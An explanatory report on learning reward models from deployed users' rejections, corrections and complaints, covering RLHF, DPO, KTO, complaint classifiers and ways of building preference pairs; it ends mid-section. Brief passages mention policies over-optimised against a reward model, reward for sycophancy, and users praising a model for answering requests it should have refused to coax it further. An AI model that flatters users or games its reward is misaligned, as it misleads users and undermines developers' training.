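# Learning reward models from rejections and corrections of deployed language models

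## Reward models and where their data come from

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, which should be higher the better people would judge the response to be. Developers train reward models on records of human judgements, then train a language model to write responses that score well. Most of those judgements have come from people paid to compare responses. Another source is the users of deployed language models, who reject some outputs and correct others as they work. A developer can record these rejections and corrections, train a reward model on them, and use it to update the deployed model, hoping that users will reject fewer outputs from the next version.

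In this report, the operator is the person or organisation that runs a deployed model or reviews its outputs, such as a firm with a chatbot on its help page or a programmer who approves each step a coding assistant proposes. The user sends the requests, so the programmer is both operator and user. A rejection is any act that refuses an output without supplying a better one, such as a thumbs-down, a discarded suggestion, a denied action or a request to try again. A correction says or shows what the output should have been, through an edit or a message that names the fault. Friction is any sign in the logs that a task went badly although nobody gave a verdict, such as the user rephrasing a request, undoing a change, interrupting the model or giving up.

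### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard route from judgements to behaviour. It begins with a language model that developers have already tuned on examples of good responses. The rest of the procedure, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out in much this form, has four steps:

1. Developers give the model a set of prompts and draw two or more responses to each.
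2. People read the responses to a prompt and mark the one they prefer. Each choice makes a preference pair: two responses to one prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected.
3. Developers fit a reward model to the pairs. They often start from a copy of the language model and add a final layer that puts out a score instead of the next word.
4. The language model now writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty holds the model near its starting point.

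In step 4, the model being trained is called the policy, a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The penalty measures the policy's distance from the fixed copy, which is called the reference policy.

The labels in a preference pair are relative. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, points out that the chosen answer need not be correct. It only has to be preferred to the other responses shown, and all of them may be wrong. Similarly, a response can be labeled "rejected" even if nobody would have rejected it on its own.

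### What the reward model learns

Step 3 needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses one that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of response A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. If people chose A, the loss for that pair is

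loss = −log sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

with the natural logarithm, and training adjusts the reward model to bring the average loss down.

Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2. The difference is 1.0, so the model predicts that people prefer A with probability 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if they choose A and 1.31 if they choose B, which the model gave a probability of only 0.27. The gradient on the scores is proportional to one minus the probability of the choice people made, which is 0.27 if they chose A and 0.73 if they chose B. Training therefore corrects the scores more strongly when the model predicted the wrong choice, but this also means that a mistaken label on an easy pair affects the scores more than a correct one.

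The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same probability and the same loss as 1.2 and 0.2, and the constant added to both scores can vary from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, and show that equivalent functions predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy. A score of 1.2 alone therefore does not show whether a response is good, and comparisons within prompts cannot be used to rank a response to one prompt above a response to another. The data do not determine a zero point, though developers can set one by convention.

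In deployment data, a thumbs-down applies to a single response, with no second response to compare it with. The developer must either find or create a response to pair with the rejected one, or use a method that doesn't need pairs.

### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

In step 4, developers look for the policy that maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over responses the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two agree and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference would rarely produce. The number β sets how heavily the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference.

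The penalty is needed because the reward model is trained on judgements of only a certain kind of response, and its scores become unreliable on others. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. If it is set too low, the policy can be over-optimised, meaning it is trained past the point where a higher score still means a better output.

This objective has an exact solution. The best policy gives each response y the probability

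p(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where ref(y) is the reference policy's probability for y, and Z is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Take the two responses from before and suppose that the reference policy finds them equally likely. With β = 1, the best policy favours A over B by a factor of e, or 2.7. With β = 0.1 the factor is e^10, about 22,000. A modest gap in score can thus turn into near certainty, and the same holds for a modest error in score. A response to which the reference policy gives no probability at all stays at zero whatever its reward.

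Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible text. Reinforcement learning avoids this sum by approximation. It samples responses, scores them and adjusts the policy in small steps. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Rafailov and colleagues describe as complex and often unstable for this purpose.

### Training without a separate reward model

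Their own method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), turns the solution around. If the best policy follows from the reward, the reward follows from the best policy:

r(y) = β log(p(y) / ref(y)) + β log Z

Z depends on the prompt and not on the response, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Putting the remainder into the Bradley-Terry loss gives, for a pair in which people chose A over B,

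loss = −log sigmoid(β log(p(A) / ref(A)) − β log(p(B) / ref(B)))

Every term here is a probability that a language model can compute, so developers train the policy directly on the pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one. The policy can also be used as a reward model, with β times the logarithm of p(y) / ref(y) as the score. In tests on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better.

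DPO still needs pairs of responses. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) removed that requirement by training on single responses labelled good or bad. The method is named after the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, and its loss function is based on their account of how people weigh gains and losses. Training makes good responses more probable and bad ones less probable, relative to the reference policy and to a baseline for how far the policy has drifted overall. An example has little effect on training once its probability is far from that baseline in either direction. Developers can weight the two labels differently when one greatly outnumbers the other.

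KTO doesn't need equal numbers of good and bad examples, which suits deployment, where complaints and praise are rarely balanced. In one experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the good examples, and their 7-billion-parameter KTO model still beat its DPO counterpart. In another, they kept only one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. KTO then won 63.1% of comparisons against a fixed set of answers, while DPO trained on the full pairs won 60.0%. The error margins overlap, so it is safer to conclude that KTO did no worse than that it did better. The results are good evidence that a model can learn without pairs, but they don't show how good labels from real users are, because the labels in both experiments came from preference datasets whose pairs the researchers had split up.

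### Paid annotators and people in deployment

Researchers were interested in learning from deployment before today's chatbots existed. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built a chatbot that estimated the user's satisfaction from the conversation, asked what it should have said when the estimate was too low, and trained on the answers, although the "users" were crowdworkers hired to chat. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) instead hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank four to nine responses per prompt, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. People then preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. Later that year, Meta put a chatbot, BlenderBot 3, on a public website. In *BlenderBot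 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued that crowdworkers' data would not scale and might not reflect what real users care about. BlenderBot 3's successor learned from the website visitors' conversations and reactions, with crowdworkers' labels as a check. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) reported that evaluators rated 94.4% of the successor's responses good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. They also found that about 30% of participants had been abusive or had tried to trick the bot.

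Annotators are paid to compare responses side by side under written guidelines. Ouyang and colleagues screened their contractors, gave them detailed instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. Even so, two contractors agreed only about 73% of the time. They were also judging answers to prompts written by customers, and could misread what those customers wanted. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, Lambert leaves open whether labels made at work apply to end users at all.

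An operator or user sees one response, has no guidelines, and has a stake in the outcome. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) argue in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that people edit drafts because they need them, so their edits can be assumed to be of reasonable quality, whereas bought comparisons typically need checking. The assumption is sensible, but they did not test it on people, as their experiments used simulated users. Experience with the public suggests some caution. Xu and colleagues warn that users may care more about the conversation than annotators do, but still not enough to give useful feedback. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on heart reactions to Meta's assistant, and describe such signals as sparse, binary and occasionally adversarial.

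User feedback also differs from purchased labels in that the person who judges a response usually wrote the prompt. Lambert mentions an open question in the field, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether these should be two different people, since someone judging answers to their own question may reward sycophancy, or being told what they want to hear. A company that buys labels can assign the two roles to different people. Among those who give feedback during use, an operator who reviews answers to other people's requests is less exposed to this problem.

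Developers can also mix the two sources. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked documents, that people read real ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive, to improve OpenAI's models. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) identifies the readers as contractors. With this kind of arrangement, the prompts are what people really ask for, but the person judging the answer is still a stranger who has no use for it.

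### Why developers want deployment data

The most obvious reason to use feedback from deployed models is cost. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over some six weeks and a larger share of the early batches likely to be discarded. Specialists in mathematics or coding are in demand and can need booking weeks ahead. Users, by contrast, give feedback in the course of using the model. Ethayarajh and colleagues call good-or-bad labels "more abundant, cheaper, and faster to collect" than preferences. Tahaei (2026) makes a similar case in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a study carried out with eBay, but adds that the feedback tool has to be usable and that current ones are often hard to find and unclearly worded.

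The volume of paid labels grows with the labelling budget, while the volume of user data grows with usage, as Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) write in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. InstructGPT's reward model drew on 33,000 prompts. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a code-completion model that handled over 400 million requests a day, with a record of whether programmers accepted each suggestion. Few products get nearly that many requests, and most chatbot responses draw no explicit reaction.

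Of the three arguments, the one from realism is the hardest to settle. Cursor, the company behind that model, also trains a coding agent, and its engineers observe that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it. With data from real users, there is no need to simulate that person. Real requests are also more varied than those in annotated datasets, though not always by much. Jin and colleagues took 500 requests from each of three datasets and measured how much the requests in each differed in meaning, on average. Real conversations with ChatGPT scored 0.865, and two widely used annotated datasets scored 0.848 and 0.751. Real data also comes from a variety of people, which can improve the reward model. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on pairs of equal-sized datasets, one with ten times as many users as the other. The data from more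 users gave the better model at every size they tried.

Deployment data are also realistic in the outputs being judged. Lambert reports that RLHF works best with on-policy data, meaning judgements on responses from the model being trained or a close relative. A buyer of annotations has to arrange this for each batch. When users reject a deployed model's output, they are judging that model's own mistakes, so the data are on-policy at least until the next update.

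Whether this data produces a better reward model depends on the test. Peng and colleagues trained theirs on 186,000 responses from public ChatGPT conversations, using another language model to infer each user's satisfaction from the next message, and bought no preference pairs. On the hard portion of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model picks the accurate answer when style and length favor the inaccurate one, their 8-billion-parameter version was right 69.7% of the time. The best of eight conventional reward models, some of them far larger, was right 62.8% of the time. On RewardBench, a more general test, their model scored 86.0% and the best conventional model scored 95.1%.

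## How rejections and corrections are recorded

A developer can train on a rejection only if the product logs it. A usable record includes the conversation so far, the response, the person's reaction and the version of the model that wrote the response. Without the version, the developer can't tell whether the data are still on-policy. The table lists the reactions that a deployed system can log.

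| Signal | What the person did | What the system stores | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | Clicked a button under a response, perhaps adding a reason | The response, the vote and any comment | Usually, which part was bad and what would have been better |
| Regenerate | Asked for another response to the same prompt | Both responses | Whether the first was bad or the user wanted a choice |
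| Discarded suggestion | Dismissed a suggestion or typed past it | The suggestion and its context | Whether the person read it |
| Undo | Accepted an output, then reversed it | The output and the time until the reversal | Whether the output was wrong or the plan changed |
| Denied action | Refused permission for a step an agent proposed | The proposed step and the refusal | Whether the step was dangerous, useless or badly timed |
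| Interruption | Stopped an agent while it was working | Every step up to that point | Which step was the problem |
| Edit | Changed the output before using it | Both versions | Whether the changes fixed faults or added facts the model never had |
| Complaint | Wrote that the response was wrong, or asked again in other words | The text of the message | Whether the message is a complaint at all, until someone classifies it |
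| Switching models | Sent the request to a different model | The names of both models, sometimes both responses | Whether the reason was quality, price, speed or curiosity |
| Leaving | Sent nothing more | The time of the last message | Whether the person had finished or given up |

When the log contains only indirect signs of possible dissatisfaction, such as an undo, an interruption or a switch to another model, the developer has to guess what the user thought of the output. This is hardest with agents because they work in many steps. A programmer may interrupt after the agent has run thirty commands, and the log doesn't show which one went wrong.

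Feedback buttons are easier to interpret, but few people press them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) put the share of users willing to give explicit feedback at 1–3% in *DRIFT*, a paper on training from users' dissatisfaction. Microsoft observes that people used to give feedback through clicks, ratings and surveys, and now also give it in their messages to chatbots.

### Finding complaints in conversation logs

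The log stores complaints as ordinary text, so each one has to be identified as a complaint. There are too many conversations for people to read, so developers use a language model to classify them.

One method, SPUR (Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics), comes from Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*. They developed it on conversations with Microsoft's chatbot Bing Copilot, some of which users had rated with a thumb. It has three steps:

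1. GPT-4 reads each rated conversation and lists up to three ways in which the user showed satisfaction or dissatisfaction.
2. GPT-4 condenses these lists into two rubrics of ten items each, one for satisfaction and one for dissatisfaction. The lists don't fit into one prompt, so it works through them in batches and carries the rubric over from each batch to the next.
3. For a new conversation, GPT-4 decides whether each of the twenty items applies. An item that doesn't apply scores 0. One that does scores from 1 to 10, depending on how much it probably affected the user's overall satisfaction.

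The result is

score = sum of satisfaction items − sum of dissatisfaction items

Suppose a user points out a factual mistake (−7 points), asks for a revision (−5), and then thanks the chatbot (+4). The conversation scores −8, and the developer can see which items produced that score.

Each product needs its own rubric. When Lin and colleagues repeated the procedure on conversations about bookings, eight of the ten dissatisfaction items were new. Customers were unhappy, for example, when the system left them to do the searching or when they had to settle for an option they liked less.

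Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, use no ratings and sort feedback into five predefined categories. Four are negative: the user rephrases the request, points out an error and says how to fix it, points out an error without saying how to fix it, or asks for something the response should already have contained. The fifth is praise. They prompt Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model, with a definition and an example of each category, and instruct it to return the category and the user's exact words. A script then discards any result whose quoted words don't appear in one of the user's messages, which removes invented quotations.

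SPUR scores a whole conversation, while this method picks out particular words from the user and so identifies the response they refer to. A developer who wants preference pairs needs to know which response the user disliked. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore adapted SPUR's rubrics, cut them to nine items each, and had GPT-4 apply them message by message to WildChat. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their logs.

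### How accurate the extraction is

For a classifier that detects complaints, precision is the share of flagged messages that are complaints, and recall is the share of complaints that the classifier flags.

On Copilot conversations, SPUR reached a precision of 76.3% and a recall of 77.2%, averaged over satisfied and dissatisfied users, after learning from about 400 rated examples. A reward model trained for RLHF had a precision of 43.6%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its training data, which came from people judging conversations they had not taken part in. The test used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the correct answers, so it is unknown how well SPUR estimates the satisfaction of users who never leave a rating.

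The task is harder for individual messages. Shi and colleagues had four annotators label 50 conversations and compared GPT-4's labels with theirs. When GPT-4 labeled a message as dissatisfied, it was right 83.3% of the time (precision), but it found only 48.4% of the dissatisfied messages (recall). The annotators also had trouble agreeing on dissatisfaction. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.54, and GPT-4's kappa with the final labels was 0.50.

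Don-Yehiya and colleagues got weaker results from their smaller model. They found 101 cases of feedback by hand. The model marked 134, of which 58 matched, for a precision of 43% and a recall just under 60%. Only 38 of the matches were in the right category, though the model never labeled praise as a complaint or the reverse. The researchers consider many of the false positives debatable. In one, a user asked the chatbot how it worked and then whether they could build one on their own computer. The model classified the second question as a request for missing detail, but the annotator considered it a new request. The method produced 173,859 examples of feedback from a much larger collection. If its precision was the same there, nearly 100,000 of them are passages the annotator would not have marked.

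Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) ran the most demanding test in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. GPT-4o-mini, with a prompt they had improved, detected feedback with 61.1% precision and 35.9% recall. On shorter excerpts that always ended in feedback, it recognised 69.2% of cases. High accuracy on hand-picked excerpts therefore does not reliably predict performance on a full log.

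Newer classifiers may do better. Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to label WildChat messages, checked 200 of the labels by hand, and judged most of the positive and negative ones correct. About 86% of the messages labeled neutral were new requests, and 14% were follow-up questions related to the response.

### Why the counts differ

Published figures for how often users give feedback range from a few per cent to more than half.

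| Source | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 10,000 follow-up messages in WildChat | 82% neutral, 17% negative, 1% positive |
| Shi and colleagues | 148,715 WildChat conversations with more than one exchange | 9.1% with dissatisfaction, 3.7% with satisfaction |
| Wang and colleagues | 88,920 unique conversations in the WildFeedback data | 12.0% with dissatisfaction, 5.0% with satisfaction |
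| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | 223 conversations from a chatbot comparison site, read by hand | 77 conversations (35%) with feedback of either kind |

Much of the spread comes from what researchers count as feedback. In the 34 conversations they drew at random from WildChat, Liu and colleagues marked 30 of the 34 second messages as feedback, and 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. They count a request to label the y-axis of a plot as feedback, because it implies that the first plot fell short. Peng and colleagues call a message neutral unless it clearly expresses a judgement. Even within WildFeedback, half of the dissatisfaction that annotators found consisted of requests for revision, but someone who asks for a shorter draft may have been happy with the long one.

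The measured rate of dissatisfaction also depends on whether one counts conversations or messages. In Shi and colleagues' data, dissatisfaction appears in 9.1% of conversations but only 4.4% of messages, because one complaint is enough to mark a whole conversation. Correcting the message rate for the classifier's errors, by multiplying it by precision and dividing by recall, raises it to about 7.6%, if the accuracy measured on 50 conversations holds for the rest.

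Studies also exclude different conversations, which affects the percentages they report. Don-Yehiya and colleagues dropped every conversation with only one question and one answer, since the user had no later message in which to react. This cut the collection from a million conversations to 334,319. Their classifier found feedback in 115,312 of these, which is 34% of the conversations they kept (their own rounded figure is "∼30%") and 12% of the million. Shi's and Wang's percentages differ for a similar reason. Wang and colleagues count only unique conversations, which lowers the total by 40% but the number with dissatisfaction by only 22%.

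In all four counts, complaints outnumber praise, by ratios from about 2 to 1 up to 17 to 1. Don-Yehiya and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that correcting the model may get users a better answer, while thanking it gains them nothing.

### Coding agents and support staff

People who work with coding agents object more often than people who chat. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers, with data up to September 2026. In sessions with Anthropic's agent Claude Code, users interrupted in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3%. Code that doesn't run gives the user something definite to complain about, which may explain part of the difference from chat.

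*SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a study that simulates users of coding agents, also used a language model to label pushback. The model needs a rule for telling an objection from the next instruction. Its prompt counts a question as pushback if the question casts doubt on a choice the agent made, and excludes messages that add information the agent could not have had. The exclusion matters for training because a model shouldn't lose reward for not knowing a fact that nobody had told it.

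Programmers also judge an agent's code by keeping it or leaving it out. Of all the code that agents wrote in these sessions, 59.4% ended up in a commit, a saved version of the project. People left out 29.8%, and the agents themselves overwrote most of the rest.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the individual actions the agent asks permission for, but reject 39% of the plans it presents. People read plans and have opinions about them, so a rejected plan probably contains more information than a denied command. Denials are also becoming rarer. Since August 2026, new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team subscriptions have started in a mode where a classifier reviews actions in the user's place, and 62% of users had already switched off at least some permission requests.

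In customer support, a company can ask its staff for much fuller records. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Airbnb in which 40 support workers labelled a model's drafts while handling more than 5,000 real cases. The system shows two drafts in random order. The worker marks which is better and by how much, records whether they adopted a draft and why, rates the help documents the model used, and names any it should have used but didn't. Each worker labelled about 11 cases a day and handled about as many customers as colleagues who labelled none.

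Reviewers then compared the labels with the replies that customers received. Agreement was 0.832 for preferences and 0.775 for adoption when workers labelled during their work, compared with 0.635 and 0.721 when Airbnb had collected such labels offline. Even so, the adoption score suggests that more than a fifth of the records conflicted with what the worker sent. Workers identified missing documents more reliably before closing the case than afterwards, with agreement of 76.5% against 63.9%, presumably because they forget what they had to look up.

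### What silence can mean

If a user neither edits an output nor complains about it, the output may have been good. The user may also not have read it, not have noticed a fault, or have given up. A developer who counts silence as approval rewards the output equally in all of these cases.

Users often don't point out a chatbot's errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite earlier annotations of 100 conversations with the chatbot that Hancock and colleagues built in 2019. The chatbot made 48 errors, but users gave feedback only 11 times. About two thirds of the million conversations mentioned above ended after a single answer, and the log doesn't show which of those users had what they wanted and which went elsewhere.

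Acceptance is a doubtful measure of quality, as coding sessions show. Programmers kept 65.0% of what agents produced when agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code, compared with 55.9% when people and agents wrote it together. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher rate could mean better output or less scrutiny. Their security scan found that commits written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per thousand lines, compared with 0.15 for commits written jointly. This supports the explanation that programmers scrutinized the code less, but doesn't prove it.

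Abandoned sessions can be missing from the data altogether. A language model gave the sessions in SWE-chat an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100, but this average covers only the sessions that the logging tool captured. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average would be 58.6 if 20% of all sessions had been abandoned without being captured and deserved a zero.

An approval can be weak evidence that the user judged an action to be safe. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own projects, but the decline fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as "approval fatigue".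 An approval late in a long session is therefore weaker evidence than one at the start, and a developer could give it less weight.

### Who gives feedback

Users who give feedback are not a random sample. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 1% of them click thumbs up, while 10% of the 100 dissatisfied users click thumbs down. The log then contains nine thumbs up and ten thumbs down, so a product that satisfies 90% of its users appears to satisfy fewer than half. Developers could correct for this if they knew the two click rates, but estimating those rates requires knowing how the users who didn't click felt.

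Wang and colleagues note that users who click the feedback buttons often hold extreme opinions. The bias also depends on how users give feedback. Lin and colleagues ran two small classifiers, one for gratitude and one for negative remarks, on a week of Copilot traffic and compared the results with the thumbs ratings. Users gave more positive feedback by thumb and more negative feedback in writing, so a developer who logs only one of the two gets a skewed ratio of positive to negative feedback.

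Positive feedback also has a selection problem. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts behind it were slightly more toxic than average. In examples they read, users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused, and some did so to coax it into going further. Refusals explain few of the complaints, because they made up less than 3% of responses in every group the researchers sampled.

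New users let Claude Code run without approving its steps in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises as they gain experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, which covers the same Anthropic study, adds that experienced users interrupt more often. Denied actions therefore come disproportionately from beginners, and interruptions from experienced users.

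Public research on coding agents also relies on volunteers. All 20,574 sessions in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) come from programmers who had published their logs or agreed to share them, and Baumann and colleagues describe their own contributors as early adopters. A company that logs its own product avoids this selection bias, but its feedback still comes mainly from users who choose to react. Airbnb's arrangement comes closest to removing that choice, because labelling drafts was part of the job for all 40 workers.

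## Making preference pairs from rejections

A customer asks a shop's chatbot when a refund will arrive. The model drafts a reply promising the money within 14 days, although the shop's policy is 30. The operator reviewing the draft rejects it with the note "Not this, try again." The log now holds a prompt and a rejected response. This is only half of a preference pair, because the Bradley-Terry loss also needs a response that people would prefer to the rejected one, which nobody has written. If the operator had typed the right number, or even said that the date was wrong, the note would have been a correction and the developer would know what was wrong with the reply.

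A developer can avoid the problem by training on single labelled responses, as Peng and colleagues did for their reward model. But most published work builds pairs, and Peng and colleagues describe rewriting the rejected response as a widely used approach. Every way of finding the chosen response assumes some reason why it is better than the rejected one, and usually no person checks whether it is.

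### Where the chosen half can come from

The developer can also pair a rejected response with a later one that the user accepted, as when an operator asks for another draft and sends that one to the customer. None of the other methods provides a replacement approved by the person who rejected the original. Such cases are rare. Wang and colleagues found 491 in the WildFeedback data, fewer than one for every twenty conversations in which a user was dissatisfied.

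The assumption is that the later response is also the better answer to the original request. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, a paper on adapting models to individual users, write it as an inequality. If R(y, x) is the user's satisfaction with response y to request x, then after a message that contains feedback

average of [R(later response, first request) − R(earlier response, first request)] > 0

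This only has to hold on average. In a single conversation, the model may misunderstand the feedback, or the user may be moving on to the next step of the task or asking for something new rather than requesting a revision.

Liu and colleagues used a reward model to compare replies that drew a complaint with the replies that came next, whether or not the user accepted them. When the model's input included the complaint, it rated the later reply higher in 58% of cases from a chatbot comparison site and 74% from WildChat. When the input included only the original request, the figures were 25% and 29%. These lower figures matter because preference pairs usually omit the complaint, so a model trained on them must infer what the user would have added.

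In the refund case, the operator might accept a second draft that gives 30 days, which makes a good pair with the rejected draft. They might also accept "Your refund is on its way", which is not false but doesn't answer the customer.

One way to turn a rejection into a preference pair is to have a stronger model write a new response. WildFeedback (Shi et al.) cuts each conversation just before the reply that drew the complaint and uses the earlier part as the prompt. GPT-4 summarises what the user wanted, for example concise and direct answers. It then answers the prompt with this summary as a standing instruction, along with an instruction to be safe. Its answer becomes the chosen response, and the logged reply becomes the rejected one.

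This method assumes that a stronger model will satisfy the user if it is told what the user wanted. Shi and colleagues checked 500 pairs, using GPT-4 as the judge, and found that over 70% of GPT-4's chosen answers matched the user's preferences. They kept all the GPT-4 pairs, so the chosen answer may not match in more than a quarter of them. The check is rough, since GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 57% of the time on such comparisons, and the annotators agreed with each other 63% of the time.

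They also built a version in which the model being trained writes both replies in each pair, one with the summary and one without. Small models followed the summary only about half the time, so they discarded the pairs that failed the check. These pairs don't include the reply that the user rejected.

In the refund example, the rejection would show GPT-4 only that the operator wanted a different answer. If the prompt included the shop's policy, GPT-4 would probably find the 30-day figure there. Without the policy, it might write "5 to 10 business days" because many shops do. If it did, the reward model would learn to prefer one wrong answer to another.

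**A rewrite guided by the user's follow-up.** In Jin and colleagues' approach, reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), the model that wrote the reply reads the user's next message and revises the reply. Its instructions are to keep the length similar unless the user wants more, to follow safety guidelines even if the user suggests otherwise, and not to mention the feedback. This assumes that a model can repair its own mistake once it has read the user's reaction. A message like "Not this, try again" contains very little information about what was wrong, so the model might well change the tone of the refund draft and leave the date unchanged.

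DRIFT, the method of Wang and colleagues, pairs the rejected reply with a new one sampled from the model being trained. It assumes that the model's usual answer is better than the one the user rejected. This is reasonable for occasional errors but not for frequent ones. If the shop's model writes "14 days" in 80% of its drafts and gets no useful hint, about 80% of the new samples will contain the same error.

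### When the chosen half repeats the fault

Suppose the rejected draft is "You will have your refund within 14 days" and the rewrite is "I'm so sorry about the wait! You will have your refund within 14 days." The developer's script labels the rewrite as chosen because it came after the complaint.

To see what a reward model learns from this pair, suppose that its score is a sum of parts, with a for the promise of 14 days and b for the apology. The difference between the scores is

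r(chosen) − r(rejected) = (a + b) − a = b

The date cancels out, and training raises b. The loss falls as expected, and the other training statistics look normal. But a policy trained on this reward will apologise more often and still promise the money in 14 days.

Automatic filters may not catch such a pair. RLHI discards a rewrite if a reward model scores it below the original, but a reward model without access to the shop's policy has no basis for penalizing the date and may reward the apology.

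Some evidence suggests that models often keep an error after someone points it out. *Feedback Friction* (2025) gave models clear and accurate feedback on their wrong answers over several rounds. On every task, errors persisted mainly because the models failed to take in the feedback. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models that use software tools. When a failed call and its error message stayed in the transcript, all six became more likely to repeat the call exactly, mostly because its text was there to copy. Tool calls are more rigid than prose, so the effect may be weaker for a refund letter. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with any method that shows the model its rejected reply while asking for a better one. WildFeedback leaves that reply out of the prompt, so GPT-4 can't copy it, though it can still make the same mistake independently.

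A developer could check whether the two responses in a preference pair differ on the disputed claim, but a rejection alone doesn't identify that claim.

It is also possible to train on follow-up messages without a chosen half. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, compute the probability of each word in the logged reply twice, with and without the user's next message in the prompt. Each word then gets the score

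log p(word | prompt, follow-up, earlier words) − log p(word | prompt, earlier words)

Training makes words with positive scores more probable and words with negative scores less probable. If the operator had written that the date was wrong, "14" would probably get a strongly negative score, and the probabilities of the other words would hardly change. "Not this, try again" would give the model little basis for scoring the number differently from the other words. Training on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations raised an 8-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval2, a general test of answer quality, from 49.3% to 51.9%. However, the method updates the policy directly, so it doesn't produce a reward model that the developer could use elsewhere.

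### What WildFeedback and RLHI achieved

Shi and colleagues trained three small models on WildFeedback. They trained each model to imitate the chosen answers for one pass through the data, then trained it on the pairs with DPO for a second pass. The length-adjusted win rate of Microsoft's Phi 3 on AlpacaEval2 rose from 24.3% to 34.9%. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions, it rose from 15.4% to 32.4%.

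Most of this gain doesn't depend on user feedback. The researchers also trained Phi 3 on GPT-4's answers to prompts from UltraFeedback, a standard dataset with no users in it, and reached 32.5% and 30.5%. Another model, Qwen 2, scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval2 when trained on GPT-4's answers to UltraFeedback prompts (40.6%) than when trained on WildFeedback (39.4%). The user data did help on held-out WildFeedback conversations, where Llama 3 trained on WildFeedback beat its UltraFeedback counterpart 45.5% of the time and lost 38.8%. Its win rate rose to 50.8% when the judge was given the user's preferences.

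The experiments with RLHI isolate the effect of the user's message more cleanly. Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on conversations from 1,268 WildChat users. They had a model summarise each user's habits in up to five points and included this summary, which they call a persona, in the prompt during DPO training. In the baseline, the model wrote its new responses without seeing its earlier reply or the user's reaction.

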